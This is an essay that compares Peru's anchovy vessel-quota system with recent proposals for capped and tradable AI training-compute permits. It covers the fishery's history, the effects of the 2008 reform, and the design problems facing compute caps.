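# Peru's anchovy fishing quotas as a model for tradable training-compute quotas

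## The anchovy fishery, catch quotas and training compute

Peru's anchovy fishery is one of the largest single-species fisheries in the world. Since 2009 the government has given each industrial vessel a fixed percentage of the fleet's seasonal catch limit. Before that, every boat fished against one shared limit until it ran out. Few developing countries had tried individual quotas of this kind. Tveteras, Paredes and Peña-Torres, in *Individual Fishing Quotas in Peru*, cite a count of 18 countries with transferable quotas in 2006, of which only six were developing countries.

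People often call Peru's anchovy quotas individual transferable quotas (ITQs), which are rights to a share of the catch that the holder can sell or lease separately from the boat. The label is imprecise because the Peruvian quotas were only ever partly transferable, and an owner cannot simply sell the quota share and keep the vessel. This restriction matters to anyone who would copy the design elsewhere, for instance to ration the computing power that companies use to train advanced AI models.

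### The fish and the fleets

The Peruvian anchovy, or anchoveta (*Engraulis ringens*), is about 12 centimetres long and lives in the cold, nutrient-rich water of the Humboldt Current. People eat very little of the catch. Factories cook and press the fish, dry and mill the solids into fishmeal, a protein-rich flour, and spin the pressed liquid in a centrifuge to get the oil. Most fishmeal and fish oil goes to feed farmed fish. In 2021, aquaculture used more than 87% of the world's fishmeal and 74% of its fish oil, according to the OECD's *The state of fisheries and aquaculture in Peru*. Peru is the top producer and exporter of fishmeal. In 2022 it landed 4.1 million tonnes of anchoveta, about 77% of its marine catch by weight, and made 976,405 tonnes of meal.

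Peru's government manages two anchovy stocks separately. The northern-central stock, north of latitude 16°S, yields about 90% of landings. The OECD's *Fisheries management in Peru* gives its biomass (the total weight of fish in the water) as 6 to 11 million tonnes. The southern stock, which Peru shares with Chile, has ranged from 250,000 to 2 million tonnes in recent years. In principle, the northern-central fishery opens twice a year, from April to June and from November to January, and closes in between while the fish spawn. Before each season, the state marine research institute (IMARPE) estimates the size of the stock, and the Ministry of Production (PRODUCE) then sets the catch limit.

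Two industrial fleets work under that limit. Both use purse seines, nets that close around a school of fish. The steel fleet belongs mostly to large companies that also own the factories that process the catch. Tveteras and colleagues report that in 2009 the seven largest companies held half the fishing fleet and made 80% of the fishmeal. The wooden boats, known locally as "Vikings", are smaller and belong mostly to individuals. *Interdecadal variability of anchoveta abundance and overcapacity of the fishery in Peru* (Fréon, Bouchon and colleagues, 2008) describes owners with a single boat, or a share in one with relatives or neighbours. It counts roughly 600 vessels in each fleet shortly before the reform, but the steel fleet landed over 85% of the catch. Artisanal boats, which work close to shore, are outside the quota system and may catch anchoveta only for people to eat.

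### From the 1970 record to the 2008 decree

Industrial fishing for anchoveta began in the 1950s and grew very fast. In 1970 the fleet landed 12.3 million tonnes, 19% of all the fish caught in the world that year. The OECD puts the peak at 13 million tonnes, in 1971. In 1969, about two years before the stock started to collapse, a panel of scientists had recommended cutting both the fleet and the factories. IMARPE estimated in 1974 that the boats could take a third of the biomass in a single month.

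The military government nationalised the industry in 1973. Catches averaged 2.5 million tonnes a year between 1972 and 1986, according to *Catch Shares in Action*, a case study by Young and Lankester (2013) for the Environmental Defense Fund, a conservation group that promotes quotas of this type. Catches fell to a low of 23,000 tonnes in 1984. Young and Lankester blame continued overfishing. Tveteras and colleagues give more weight to El Niño, the periodic warming of the sea off Peru, but hold that poor management made the 1970s much worse than necessary. Nobody disputes that much of the fleet remained after the anchovy declined. Some owners sold vessels abroad or switched to sardine, but many boats lay idle until the mid-1980s.

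The anchovy then recovered, and investors returned. In December 1992, while Congress was not sitting, Alberto Fujimori's government issued the General Fishing Law by decree. The *Ley General de Pesca* (El Peruano, 1992) gave the ministry power to set catch limits, seasons and closed areas. Article 24 required prior authorisation to build or buy a fishing vessel. For boats that supply the fishmeal plants, the ministry could grant it only if the new vessel replaced an equal hold volume in the existing fleet, which on paper froze capacity.

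In practice, capacity more than doubled. Fréon and colleagues put the fleet's total hold at about 87,000 tonnes in 1987 and 210,000 tonnes in 2006, while the number of processing plants rose from 87 to 140. Some of the growth came before the law, and some came through a legal gap opened by a later statute, Law 26920, which let owners of wooden boats with holds of up to 110 cubic metres apply for a permit directly, without the authorisation that Article 24 required. Tveteras and colleagues also point to weak regulators and to banks that lent readily until several companies came close to bankruptcy. Hold volume is an incomplete measure of what a boat can catch, because equipment also matters, and the newer vessels had better equipment.

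The clearest result was a shorter fishing season, which fell from 336 days in 1987 to 49 in 2006, according to Fréon and colleagues. Tveteras and colleagues report a fall from 270 days in 1986 to 50 in 2007. The season shortened because the fleet was reaching the catch limit sooner, even though IMARPE's recommended annual quota had risen from 1.5 million tonnes in 1987 to around 6 million in 1994. Under a shared limit, another boat could catch whatever one boat left in the sea, so each owner had good reason to want a bigger and faster boat even when the fleet as a whole had far too many.

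The World Bank first suggested rights-based management, which includes individual quotas, in 1992. In 2006 it committed a $330 million loan to Peru for environmental policy, part of it to develop the quota programme. President Alan García issued the reform in June 2008 as Legislative Decree 1084, using powers that Congress had delegated to him to implement the trade agreement with the United States.

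The government gave its diagnosis in the decree's preamble, printed in the official gazette, El Peruano (2008). About 1,200 boats were converging on the plants in the same few days. They could catch up to 13 million tonnes, but the limits were normally between 5 and 7 million, so the seasons lasted fewer than 50 days a year. The government said that, as a result, crews threw fish back to stay within the limit, boats polluted the bays where they queued, and factories running at full capacity for a few weeks could not treat their waste properly. It valued the surplus fleet at a billion dollars.

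On those figures, between 46% and 62% of the fleet's capacity was surplus. Fréon and colleagues put the surplus at 72%. They took the record month of November 2005, when the boats landed 2.6 million tonnes of northern-central anchoveta, scaled it up to a working year of 240 days to get 20.8 million tonnes, and compared that with an average quota of 5.8 million. Scaling up from a record month probably overstates what the fleet could have sustained. But even on the lower official estimate, the fleet had about twice the capacity it needed.

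In the preamble, the government accepted that the existing rules had worked as a biological control and had helped to preserve the stock. It complained that they had failed to produce an efficient fishery, decent working conditions or a clean coast. Peru already had a catch limit in 2008, and the reform was about how to divide it.

### Limits, shares and transferable quotas

The decree works with a few quantities, and most quota systems have some version of them. The *total catch limit*, often called the total allowable catch or TAC, is the tonnage of anchovy that the industrial fleet may land in one season. PRODUCE fixes it on the basis of IMARPE's report on the biomass. The *quota share* is the percentage of that limit that belongs to a particular vessel (PMCE, from its Spanish name, in the decree). The *vessel quota* (LMCE) is the number of tonnes the vessel may actually land that season:

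vessel quota = quota share × total catch limit

The vessels' shares add up to 100%. The ministry calculated them once, mainly from past catches, and apart from a penalty for persistent non-use, they stay fixed when the catch limit changes. A boat with a 0.2% share may land 5,000 tonnes in a season with a limit of 2.5 million tonnes, and 2,000 tonnes if the next limit is 1 million. The owner knows his share but not how many tonnes it will allow him in future seasons. This suits the regulator, who can cut the total and reduce every boat's allowance in proportion without renegotiating the shares.

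The holder of an *individual transferable quota* can sell it or lease it out and still own the vessel. Peru instead uses *individual vessel quotas* (IVQs), which stay with a vessel. Under Article 7 of the decree, each share remains attached to the boat and the fishing permit from which the ministry calculated it, and nobody may transfer it separately. The main way to buy quota permanently is therefore to buy the boat.

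There are important exceptions. A company that scraps one of its vessels, for example, can permanently move that vessel's share to others it owns. Owners can also rent out quota for up to three years, but quota cannot move between the steel and wooden fleets. The OECD treats the system as distinct from ITQs for this reason, and Tveteras and colleagues call the partial transferability "an important weakness". Young and Lankester classify the programme as "transferable", though they are describing the same rules. Peru may appear in lists of ITQ successes, but most of the evidence on free trade in quotas comes from other countries.

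### Training compute

*Compute* is the usual shorthand for computing power in AI. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to produce a model, so it is a quantity, like tonnes landed. A machine's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second, and people mix up the two because their abbreviations are similar.

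In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster capable of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so they would take longer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the practice of classifying models by their training compute has continued.

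A model learns during training, when the developer runs a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One training run takes far more operations than one answer, but people ask for a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already accounted for most AI compute. A limit on training compute would therefore not cover a large part of what the chips do. The same data centres can often be used for both.

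A regulator might look at compute rather than at the models themselves because developers have generally got more capable models by using more of it, and because it is something a government can control. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, compare compute with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time.

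Researchers describe compute as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain, all of which make it easier to regulate. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. A seller or a government can refuse to supply someone with chips. Inspectors can count the chips, then estimate the operations performed from their number, speed and hours of use. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so a rule that binds those companies reaches nearly everyone downstream.

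Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some specialised models are dangerous with very little of it. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations produces more capability each year. Researchers account for this with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by an index of how efficiently the algorithms use it. A fixed limit in FLOP therefore allows more effective compute as algorithms improve, much as a fixed limit on hold volume allowed a fleet to catch more fish as its boats improved.

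A "compute cap" can limit the compute used in any single training run or the total used by all covered developers. A cap on single runs works like a speed limit and leaves nothing to share out, so only the aggregate cap resembles a total catch limit. Under an aggregate cap, a regulator could issue *compute permits*, tradable rights to use a stated amount of compute. It would then have to decide, as Peru did in 2008, who gets the permits, what holders may do with them, and how to check compliance.

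Could governments cap the total training compute of frontier developers, divide it into shares, allow some trade in them and enforce the limits, roughly as Peru has done with its anchovy fleet? The published proposals found so far for tradable compute permits draw on carbon markets rather than fisheries, so the comparison with Peru is new and needs to be justified.

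## Proposals for tradable compute quotas and the argument from Peru

At least three proposals from 2026 would let companies trade rights to computing power. In January, Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, proposed limiting the computing power that companies use for inference. In February, Christoph, in a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed limiting the compute used in the riskiest training runs. In July, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario built around a policy programme, Plan A, that includes permits for building AI chips and robots.

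All three follow the carbon-market design known as cap-and-trade. A government sets a limit on total emissions and issues allowances that add up to that limit. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare allowances to one that can't.

| Scheme | What the limit covers | How holders get their rights | Trade | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's anchovy quotas | Tonnes the industrial fleet lands in a season | Free, mainly by past catch | Restricted; shares mostly stay with the vessel | Ministry of Production |
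| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs in a set period | Auction | Between developers | Random audits, rising penalties |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used for inference in a year | Free, by formula | Between companies; unused rights carry over | A governing body, with heavy penalties |
| AI Futures Project | Growth in AI chips and robots | Auction | Cap-and-trade | National regulators, with foreign inspectors |

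### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It then caps the total compute available for those runs over some period, and developers buy permits in units of compute. The case for regulating compute is that cloud providers already meter and bill it by the hour, whereas assessing a model's capabilities always involves subjective judgement.

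The unusual part is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators look at a developer's safeguards and at how easily people could misuse its models, and their findings raise or lower the number of permits it needs:

permits required = risk multiplier × training compute

Christoph gives no values, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $500,000, and a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations. With a multiplier of 1, it needs 100 permits, which cost $50 million. Weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would raise that to 150 permits and $75 million, while strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would lower it to 80 permits and $40 million. A developer rated 1.5 would save money if it could get down to 0.8 by spending less than $35 million on security and testing. For a run ten times as large, the limit would be $350 million.

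The multiplier also means that the cap limits risk-adjusted compute rather than total compute. If the regulator issues 1,000 of these permits, developers can perform 10²⁷ operations in total when all their multipliers are 1, 1.25 × 10²⁷ when they are all 0.8, and only about 0.67 × 10²⁷ when they are all 1.5. Capping risk-adjusted compute might be an improvement if the multipliers were accurate, but they depend on evaluators' judgement, and avoiding such judgement was the main reason for regulating compute. Peru's ministry doesn't have this problem, because each tonne of anchovy uses one tonne of quota regardless of who lands it.

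Timing is another difficulty, because a developer needs its permits before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate. The regulator could go by the developer's earlier models and general security, or it could correct the bill afterwards. Christoph doesn't choose between these options.

The regulator would audit runs at random and impose escalating penalties, to make compliance cheaper than evasion without monitoring every run. In the example above, a developer that skips its permits saves $50 million. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, and audits always catch cheating, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it. The unsolved design problems Christoph lists include the risk that developers split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and the risk that governments use the monitoring to spy on private research.

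The evidence for the scheme comes from the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the permits, because European governments were also subsidising renewable energy at the same time. Christoph also cites bank capital rules, which require a bank to hold more capital against riskier assets, and concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That conclusion is easier to accept for carbon, because a tonne does about the same damage wherever it comes from. The harm from a unit of compute depends on what the developer trains with it, and Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm".

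### A limit on inference

Bornstein and Bedi have different aims. They want AI companies to use less energy, and they want smaller companies and universities to be able to compete. A governing body would give yearly allowances, counted in units of power such as megawatts, to every company that uses more than a set number of operations. A company could spend its allowances on inference, sell them or save them for a later year. The formula comes from existing carbon markets:

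allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company already performs, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the power that a fairly efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could raise it for a company that runs on clean electricity, or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

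If two companies each perform 100 units of inference and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of inference, both receive 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of inference, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. The other needs 1.25 units, or 125 allowances, so it is 25 short. Since only 20 are for sale, the companies must together save the remaining five by running less inference or running it more efficiently.

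Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away because they expect companies to move abroad if they had to pay. They exclude training because they fear that a blanket limit would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage frontier research. They also point out that inference brings in most of the revenue and causes a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. By their figures, training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day at roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations each, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ a year, nearly as much as one such training run.

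They also offer a proof that companies would use less compute under the scheme. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations has a loss (a measure of error) of *x*⁻ᵏ, where *k* describes how fast extra compute reduces it, and it pays a cost *a* for each operation. It does best at

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

With a market in allowances, every operation the company performs uses up an allowance it could have sold at a price *b*. Its real cost per operation is now *a* + *b*, and the best amount falls to

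*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.

The mathematics is right, but it proves less than it seems to. The company's allocation of free allowances does not appear in the second formula and only determines whether the company buys or sells. The whole reduction comes from the price *b*, which Bornstein and Bedi assume is above zero. If the governing body issued more allowances than companies needed, the price would fall towards zero, and so would the reduction. The European carbon market had this problem in its early years.

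More importantly, the scheme works more like a tradable efficiency standard than a fishery's total catch limit. Each allowance depends on output, so a company that runs more inference will get more allowances in later years, and the total can grow with the industry. In Peru, an owner can't get a larger share by fishing harder. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and bring the number of operations down, but a company that halves the power it needs per operation can perform the same number on half the allowances.

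They do describe an allocation rule closer to Peru's, grandfathering, in which each company receives an allowance equal to its historical emissions multiplied by a factor below one. They prefer benchmarking, citing evidence that grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in efficient technology. A later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, keeps the cap-and-trade proposal.

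A regulator worried about dangerous new capabilities would probably want the limit to cover training instead, since that is where developers make models more capable. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. American export controls left DeepSeek short of advanced chips, and it responded with methods that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. A government trying to slow AI down would see such gains as a problem, because they can make a fixed limit on compute less effective.

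### Plan A's permits for chips and robots

The AI Futures Project presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both sides can audit. They then cap the capabilities of new models and raise the cap together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts.

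None of that requires tradable permits, which come in later to deal with economic growth. Once AIs can do most jobs and help build more chips and robots, the economy expands so quickly that governments worry about the consequences and agree to limit the growth of robots and compute to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). A robot permit costs about $200,000.

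According to Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction these permits and use the money to pay citizens a dividend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the scheme isn't one of Plan A's core principles and that it limits growth to about one doubling a year. The doubling seems to refer to the economy as a whole, and the fourfold figure to the machines.

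These permits have little in common with a fishing quota, which gives its owner a new allowance of fish each season. A chip built under a permit adds to the stock of hardware, and its owner can run it for years, on training or inference. The closer Peruvian parallel is the 1992 fishing law's failed attempt to freeze the fleet's hold volume. Plan A doesn't depend on its permits in the same way, because it limits the capability of models separately.

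Each national regulator would enforce the rules on its own country's companies, and other countries would check the results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the factories that make AI chips, the customers who buy them and the data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell chips. Phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because training one frontier model on them would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's supply, which nobody could gather secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A's options would include extending cap-and-trade to it or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

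The LessWrong post *cap and trade question ai 2040* expresses doubt that the scheme would last. It compares tight limits to very high taxes, which drive business into the shadow economy. A permit price of $200,000 per robot would give manufacturers a reason to cheat. The objection seems weaker for advanced AI chips, because few factories can make them.

### Limits without trade

Governments can also restrict compute without creating tradable quotas. A draft international agreement from November 2025, intended to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, would limit the scale of AI training until developers can proceed safely. The draft accepts that the world would lose some useful AI, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it argues that the race is more dangerous. 80,000 Hours lists a milder option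 among its incremental policies, which is to make each company use 80% of its compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. A company with twice as many chips could then do twice as much research, so there would be no fixed total to divide into quotas.

Limits of this kind can stop a developer from buying up permits to carry out a larger training run, which a tradable quota can't do by itself. Suppose ten developers each hold permits for 10²⁶ operations. If one of them buys out the other nine, it can carry out a single run of 10²⁷. Total compute hasn't changed, but the largest run is now ten times the size. If the danger comes mostly from the most capable model, trade has made things worse. This hardly matters for anchovy, because ten boats landing 1,000 tonnes each take as much fish from the sea as one boat landing 10,000. A regulator that wanted tradable compute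 permits would probably need to limit single runs as well.

### The argument from Peru

Christoph's proposal draws on carbon trading and bank regulation, and Bornstein and Bedi's draws on emissions markets in Europe, China, California and South Korea. Neither proposal draws on fisheries.

A fishery might be a better guide than carbon trading. Fishing companies want the thing that the regulator counts, as AI developers want compute, and they built bigger boats to get more of a shared catch limit. A steelworks emits carbon as a by-product, and nobody builds a bigger one to emit more before the allowances run out. A few large companies also dominate both the anchovy industry and AI. Compute is more like carbon in one respect, though. An AI developer can get more from the same compute with better algorithms, as a steelworks can make the same steel with lower emissions, but a fishing company can't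 sell more anchovy than it lands.

Someone who wanted to copy Peru's design for training compute would have to defend seven premises.

1. **Individual quotas ended the race for fish.** Owners with a guaranteed tonnage should have stopped hurrying to sea and got rid of surplus boats. The race came from a shared limit, so the lesson applies most directly to a government that has capped total training compute and must stop developers from rushing to use it up. AI developers also compete to have the best model, and a guaranteed share of compute wouldn't remove that motive.

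2. **The total catch stayed within safe limits.** Quota shares divide a total and have no influence on whether it is the right one. If PRODUCE had set the limits too high, the fleet could have overfished in a perfectly orderly way.

3. **A compute cap protects something comparable to a fish stock.** Anchovy left in the sea can breed, so a company that accepts a lower catch this year may benefit next year. Supporters of a compute cap have to say what it preserves and who gains from the restraint. One candidate is time, either for safety research or for governments to prepare.

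4. **Governments can share out the rights in a way that the main parties accept.** Peru gave them away. An auction would raise money but would impose a large new cost on developers. Under an international cap, countries would also have to agree on how much each of them gets.

5. **Trade improves how holders use the rights.** The usual claim is that permits end up with whoever can make the most valuable use of them. Peru, with its restricted transfers, offers little evidence on this. For compute, the most valuable use to a company may also be the most dangerous one.

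6. **Regulators can measure what each holder uses.** Industrial boats have to bring their anchovy ashore and deliver it to a factory, where an inspector can weigh it. Operations leave nothing to weigh, so an inspector has to work from chips, electricity and records.

7. **Little that matters lies outside the system.** Peru's quotas leave out the artisanal boats. A limit on large training runs would leave out smaller runs, most inference and any developer in a country that hadn't joined.

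The argument depends on some of the seven more than others. If trade turned out to be useless or harmful, a government could still give each developer a fixed share and forbid its sale, and Peru's own restrictions would then support that design. Neither tradable nor fixed shares would work if compute couldn't be measured or if too much of it escaped the limit. The comparison with a fish stock bears on whether a cap is justified. Even if a government divided and enforced a compute cap as well as Peru divides its catch, it would have no good reason for the cap unless using less compute now protected something worth having later.

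## The race for fish and the oversized fleet

An example with two boats shows how a shared catch limit produces a race. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tonnes for the season, each boat lands 100 tonnes a day, and each tonne of anchovy earns the boat's owner $100 after the cost of catching it. The boats reach the limit in 50 days, when each has landed 5,000 tonnes and earned its owner $500,000.

Now suppose either owner can double his daily catch by spending $100,000 a season on a bigger hold and a stronger engine. If only one of them does, the boats together land 300 tonnes a day and the season ends after 33 days. The bigger boat takes two-thirds of the fish. Its owner makes $567,000 after paying for the upgrade, and the other owner makes $333,000.

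| | B keeps the old boat | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old boat | $500,000 each | A $333,000, B $567,000 |
| A upgrades | A $567,000, B $333,000 | $400,000 each |

A earns more by upgrading whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Once both have upgraded, the season lasts 25 days and each still lands 5,000 tonnes. They have spent $200,000 between them to catch the same amount of fish in half the time, and each could now gain by upgrading again. If every further doubling also cost $100,000, the fifth round would eliminate their profits and leave a season of about a day and a half.

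Even if owners agreed to hold back, a profitable fishery would attract new boats. With three of the old boats, each lands 3,333 tonnes, and newcomers keep arriving until a season's earnings barely cover the cost of a boat. Economists call the profit that a scarce resource could yield its *rent*, and losing it this way *rent dissipation*. Tveteras and colleagues cite an estimate that Peru was losing about $400 million a year this way, with a fleet between 2.5 and 4.6 times its optimal size in 2007.

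If each owner instead has a guaranteed half of the limit, the upgrade would let A land his 5,000 tonnes in 25 days instead of 50 but leave him $100,000 poorer. How fast B fishes no longer affects how much A can catch, so A can earn more only by fishing more cheaply or getting a better price. One of the two boats may also be unnecessary. If a boat costs $150,000 a season to keep in service, using one boat to catch both quotas in 100 days would save that sum, provided that the rules let quota move between boats.

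### How the fleet changed

*Examination of the Peruvian anchovy Individual Vessel Quota (IVQ) System* (Kroetz, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2016) uses the ministry's confidential record of anchovy landings, with about 393,000 entries for the fishing years 2006 to 2013, to count the boats that actually fished in the three years before the reform and the five years after it. The figures below are for the first season of each year in the northern-central region, where quotas began in 2009.

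| First season | Active steel boats | Active wooden boats | Landings (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 554 | 587 | 1.90 |
| 2007 | 552 | 628 | 2.98 |
| 2008 | 549 | 606 | 3.13 |
| 2009 | 442 | 552 | 3.42 |
| 2010 | 362 | 512 | 2.47 |
| 2011 | 360 | 507 | 3.65 |
| 2012 | 344 | 483 | 2.61 |
| 2013 | 340 | 454 | 1.99 |

The number of active steel boats hardly changed for three years, then fell by a fifth in the first season under quotas, even though the catch limit rose from 3 million to 3.5 million tonnes. By 2013 the steel fleet was 38% smaller than in 2008, and the wooden fleet was 25% smaller. The OECD reports a 40% drop in the steel fleet between 2009 and 2013, but in the landings data, the drop is that large only if the count starts before the reform. The steel companies could cut their fleets faster because most of them owned several boats and could move quota among them.

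Because the catch limit in 2013 was low, the comparison with 2011 is a better test of whether the old fleet was too big. In the first season of 2011, a quarter fewer boats fished than three years earlier (867, down from 1,155), but they landed 16% more anchovy.

The boats that stayed were larger on average, so hold capacity fell by less than the number of boats. Multiplying the number of boats by their average capacity gives about 212,000 tonnes in the first season of 2008 and 152,000 in the first season of 2013, a fall of 28%. The government had put the surplus at between 46% and 62% when it issued the decree, and by that estimate the reform had removed roughly half of the excess after five years. The fleet may have shrunk by less than this, because Kroetz and colleagues counted only boats that landed anchovy, and a boat that landed none may have been tied up in port rather than scrapped.

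The number of boats fishing each day fell much faster than the size of the fleet. Tveteras and colleagues, writing after only two years of quotas, report that the daily number fell from 869 in 2008 to 257 in 2009 and 253 in 2010. The drop from 2008 to 2009 was 70%, while the number of active boats fell by only about 14%. Most boats stayed in the fishery, but the share of the active fleet that fished on an average day fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter.

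Kroetz and colleagues found that after the reform, both fleets landed anchovy on more days of each northern-central season. The number of days didn't rise in the south, where boats reached the catch limit in only one season, so owners there had little reason to think their shares guaranteed them any fish.

Tveteras and colleagues worried that the gains were already being lost in 2010, when the number of vessels registered as active rose again. They suspected that judges had granted temporary permits to boats that didn't qualify. The landings record is less worrying, since fewer boats of both kinds landed anchovy in 2010 than in 2009.

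The quotas faced a harder test in the second season of 2010, when Peru closed the fishery early to protect young fish and the fleet landed only 38% of the limit. The economist Copes had argued in 1986 that individual quotas would work badly for fish whose numbers swing widely. If regulators cut the limit or close the fishery in mid-season, an owner who waited loses part of his allowance, so he'll hurry next time. By that argument, the race should have returned in 2011, but it didn't, at least by the measures that Kroetz and colleagues used, and the fleet kept shrinking. They suggest that setting a separate limit for each of the two seasons helps, because the ministry then has to predict the stock only a few months ahead.

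Few figures are available for the years after 2013. WeAreAquaculture's *Peru lands more than 45 thousand tons of anchovy per day* (2025) reports 355 boats operating per day in the first season of 2025. In the second season it was 327, with average landings of 29,362 tonnes a day, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Second anchovy fishing season in Peru reaches over 72% of authorized quota*. More boats went out each day than in 2009, but far fewer than in 2008.

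The race for fish doesn't seem to have come back. Dividing the tonnage landed by the daily averages in those reports gives about 37 days of fishing in the first season and 40 in the second, though neither season had finished. The fleet was landing roughly 37,000 tonnes a day, compared with around 100,000 in 2007, when it took about 5.1 million tonnes of northern-central anchovy in some 50 days.

It is less clear whether the surplus boats have come back. The OECD reports that between 2012 and 2022 the total tonnage of Peruvian vessels 24 to 45 metres long grew by 18%, and that of longer vessels by 9%. Those figures include boats that catch other species, and some of the growth in the national fleet comes from the government registering boats that already worked informally. Still, the figures suggest that the large-vessel fleet as a whole didn't keep shrinking.

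### Better fishmeal and dearer fish

Anchovy spoils quickly. During the race, boats filled their holds, queued at the plants and delivered fish that was already spoiling, which the plants had to process as fast as they could. A slower season let the plants make better fishmeal. Kroetz and colleagues use the ministry's yearbooks to show that the two best grades, prime and super-prime, rose from about 38% of Peru's production in 2006 to 61% in 2009 and 82% in 2013. The OECD reports a much smaller increase of about 12 percentage points, probably because it covers a shorter period. According to Tveteras and colleagues, the high-quality share at TASA, the largest producer, rose from 51% to 76% in the first year alone. They think the company mostly made better use of what it already had, since there was too little time to add much new machinery.

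The longer season also harmed health on land. Hansman, Hjort and León (2019), in *Interlinked Firms and the Consequences of Piecemeal Regulation*, used daily administrative and survey data to trace the effects of air pollution from the fishmeal plants. They attribute 55,000 additional hospital admissions a year for respiratory illness to the introduction of the quotas. Their explanation is that plants spread a roughly fixed amount of production, and the pollution that came with it, over more days of the year. According to the decree's preamble, the short season was to blame for the factories' pollution, and the reform would reduce it.

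Boat owners got much more for their fish, although researchers disagree about how much. *Quotas, Productivity, and Prices* (Natividad, 2016) gives the highest estimate.

| Rise in the price of anchovy | Years compared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2008 to 2009 | Tveteras and colleagues |
| 70% | 2008 to 2009 | Kroetz and colleagues |
| 160% | 2008 to 2010 | Kroetz and colleagues |
| 200% | 2008 to 2010 | Natividad |
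| 97% | 2008 to 2013 | Kroetz and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Anchovy was scarce in 2010, when the catch fell to 3.4 million tonnes from an average of 7.1 million over the previous decade, so an estimate that ends that year probably includes a temporary price spike. Even over the same two years, Natividad finds a 200% price rise using one large company's records, while Kroetz and colleagues find a 160% rise using the ministry's monthly prices, weighted by landings and adjusted for inflation.

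The gap between 37% and 70% is harder to explain, because both figures compare 2008 with 2009. The 37% figure comes from a 2010 presentation by Elsa Galarza, a former vice-minister of fisheries, and the 70% figure comes from a study she later co-wrote, which does not explain the difference. The journal version of that study, *Examination of the Peruvian Anchovy Individual Vessel Quota (IVQ) System* (Kroetz, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2019), puts the overall rise in revenue per tonne at 105% instead of 97%.

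World prices can't explain the jump in the first year. The average export price of Peruvian fishmeal rose by only 9% from 2008 to 2009, and the price of fish oil halved. But bargaining power shifted that year from the plants to the boat owners. Under the shared limit, an owner who spent a day haggling lost a day's fishing while his catch rotted, so the plants could offer him very little. With a quota, he could stay in port until he liked the price. The independent plants, which had about a fifth of the industry's processing capacity and few boats of their own, now had to compete for his fish.

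After 2009 the world market mattered more. Kroetz and colleagues found that the price of a tonne of anchovy rose from 11–14% of the export price of a tonne of fishmeal before the reform to 16–18% after it. At the midpoints of these ranges, the boats' share rose by about 36%. Since the price of anchovy had nearly doubled by 2013, the fishmeal price must have risen by about 45%, partly because the meal was better and partly because fish farms around the world wanted more of it. By this rough calculation, somewhat less than half of the rise in the anchovy price was money that had moved from the plants to the boats, which is good for boat owners but doesn't make the fishery more efficient.

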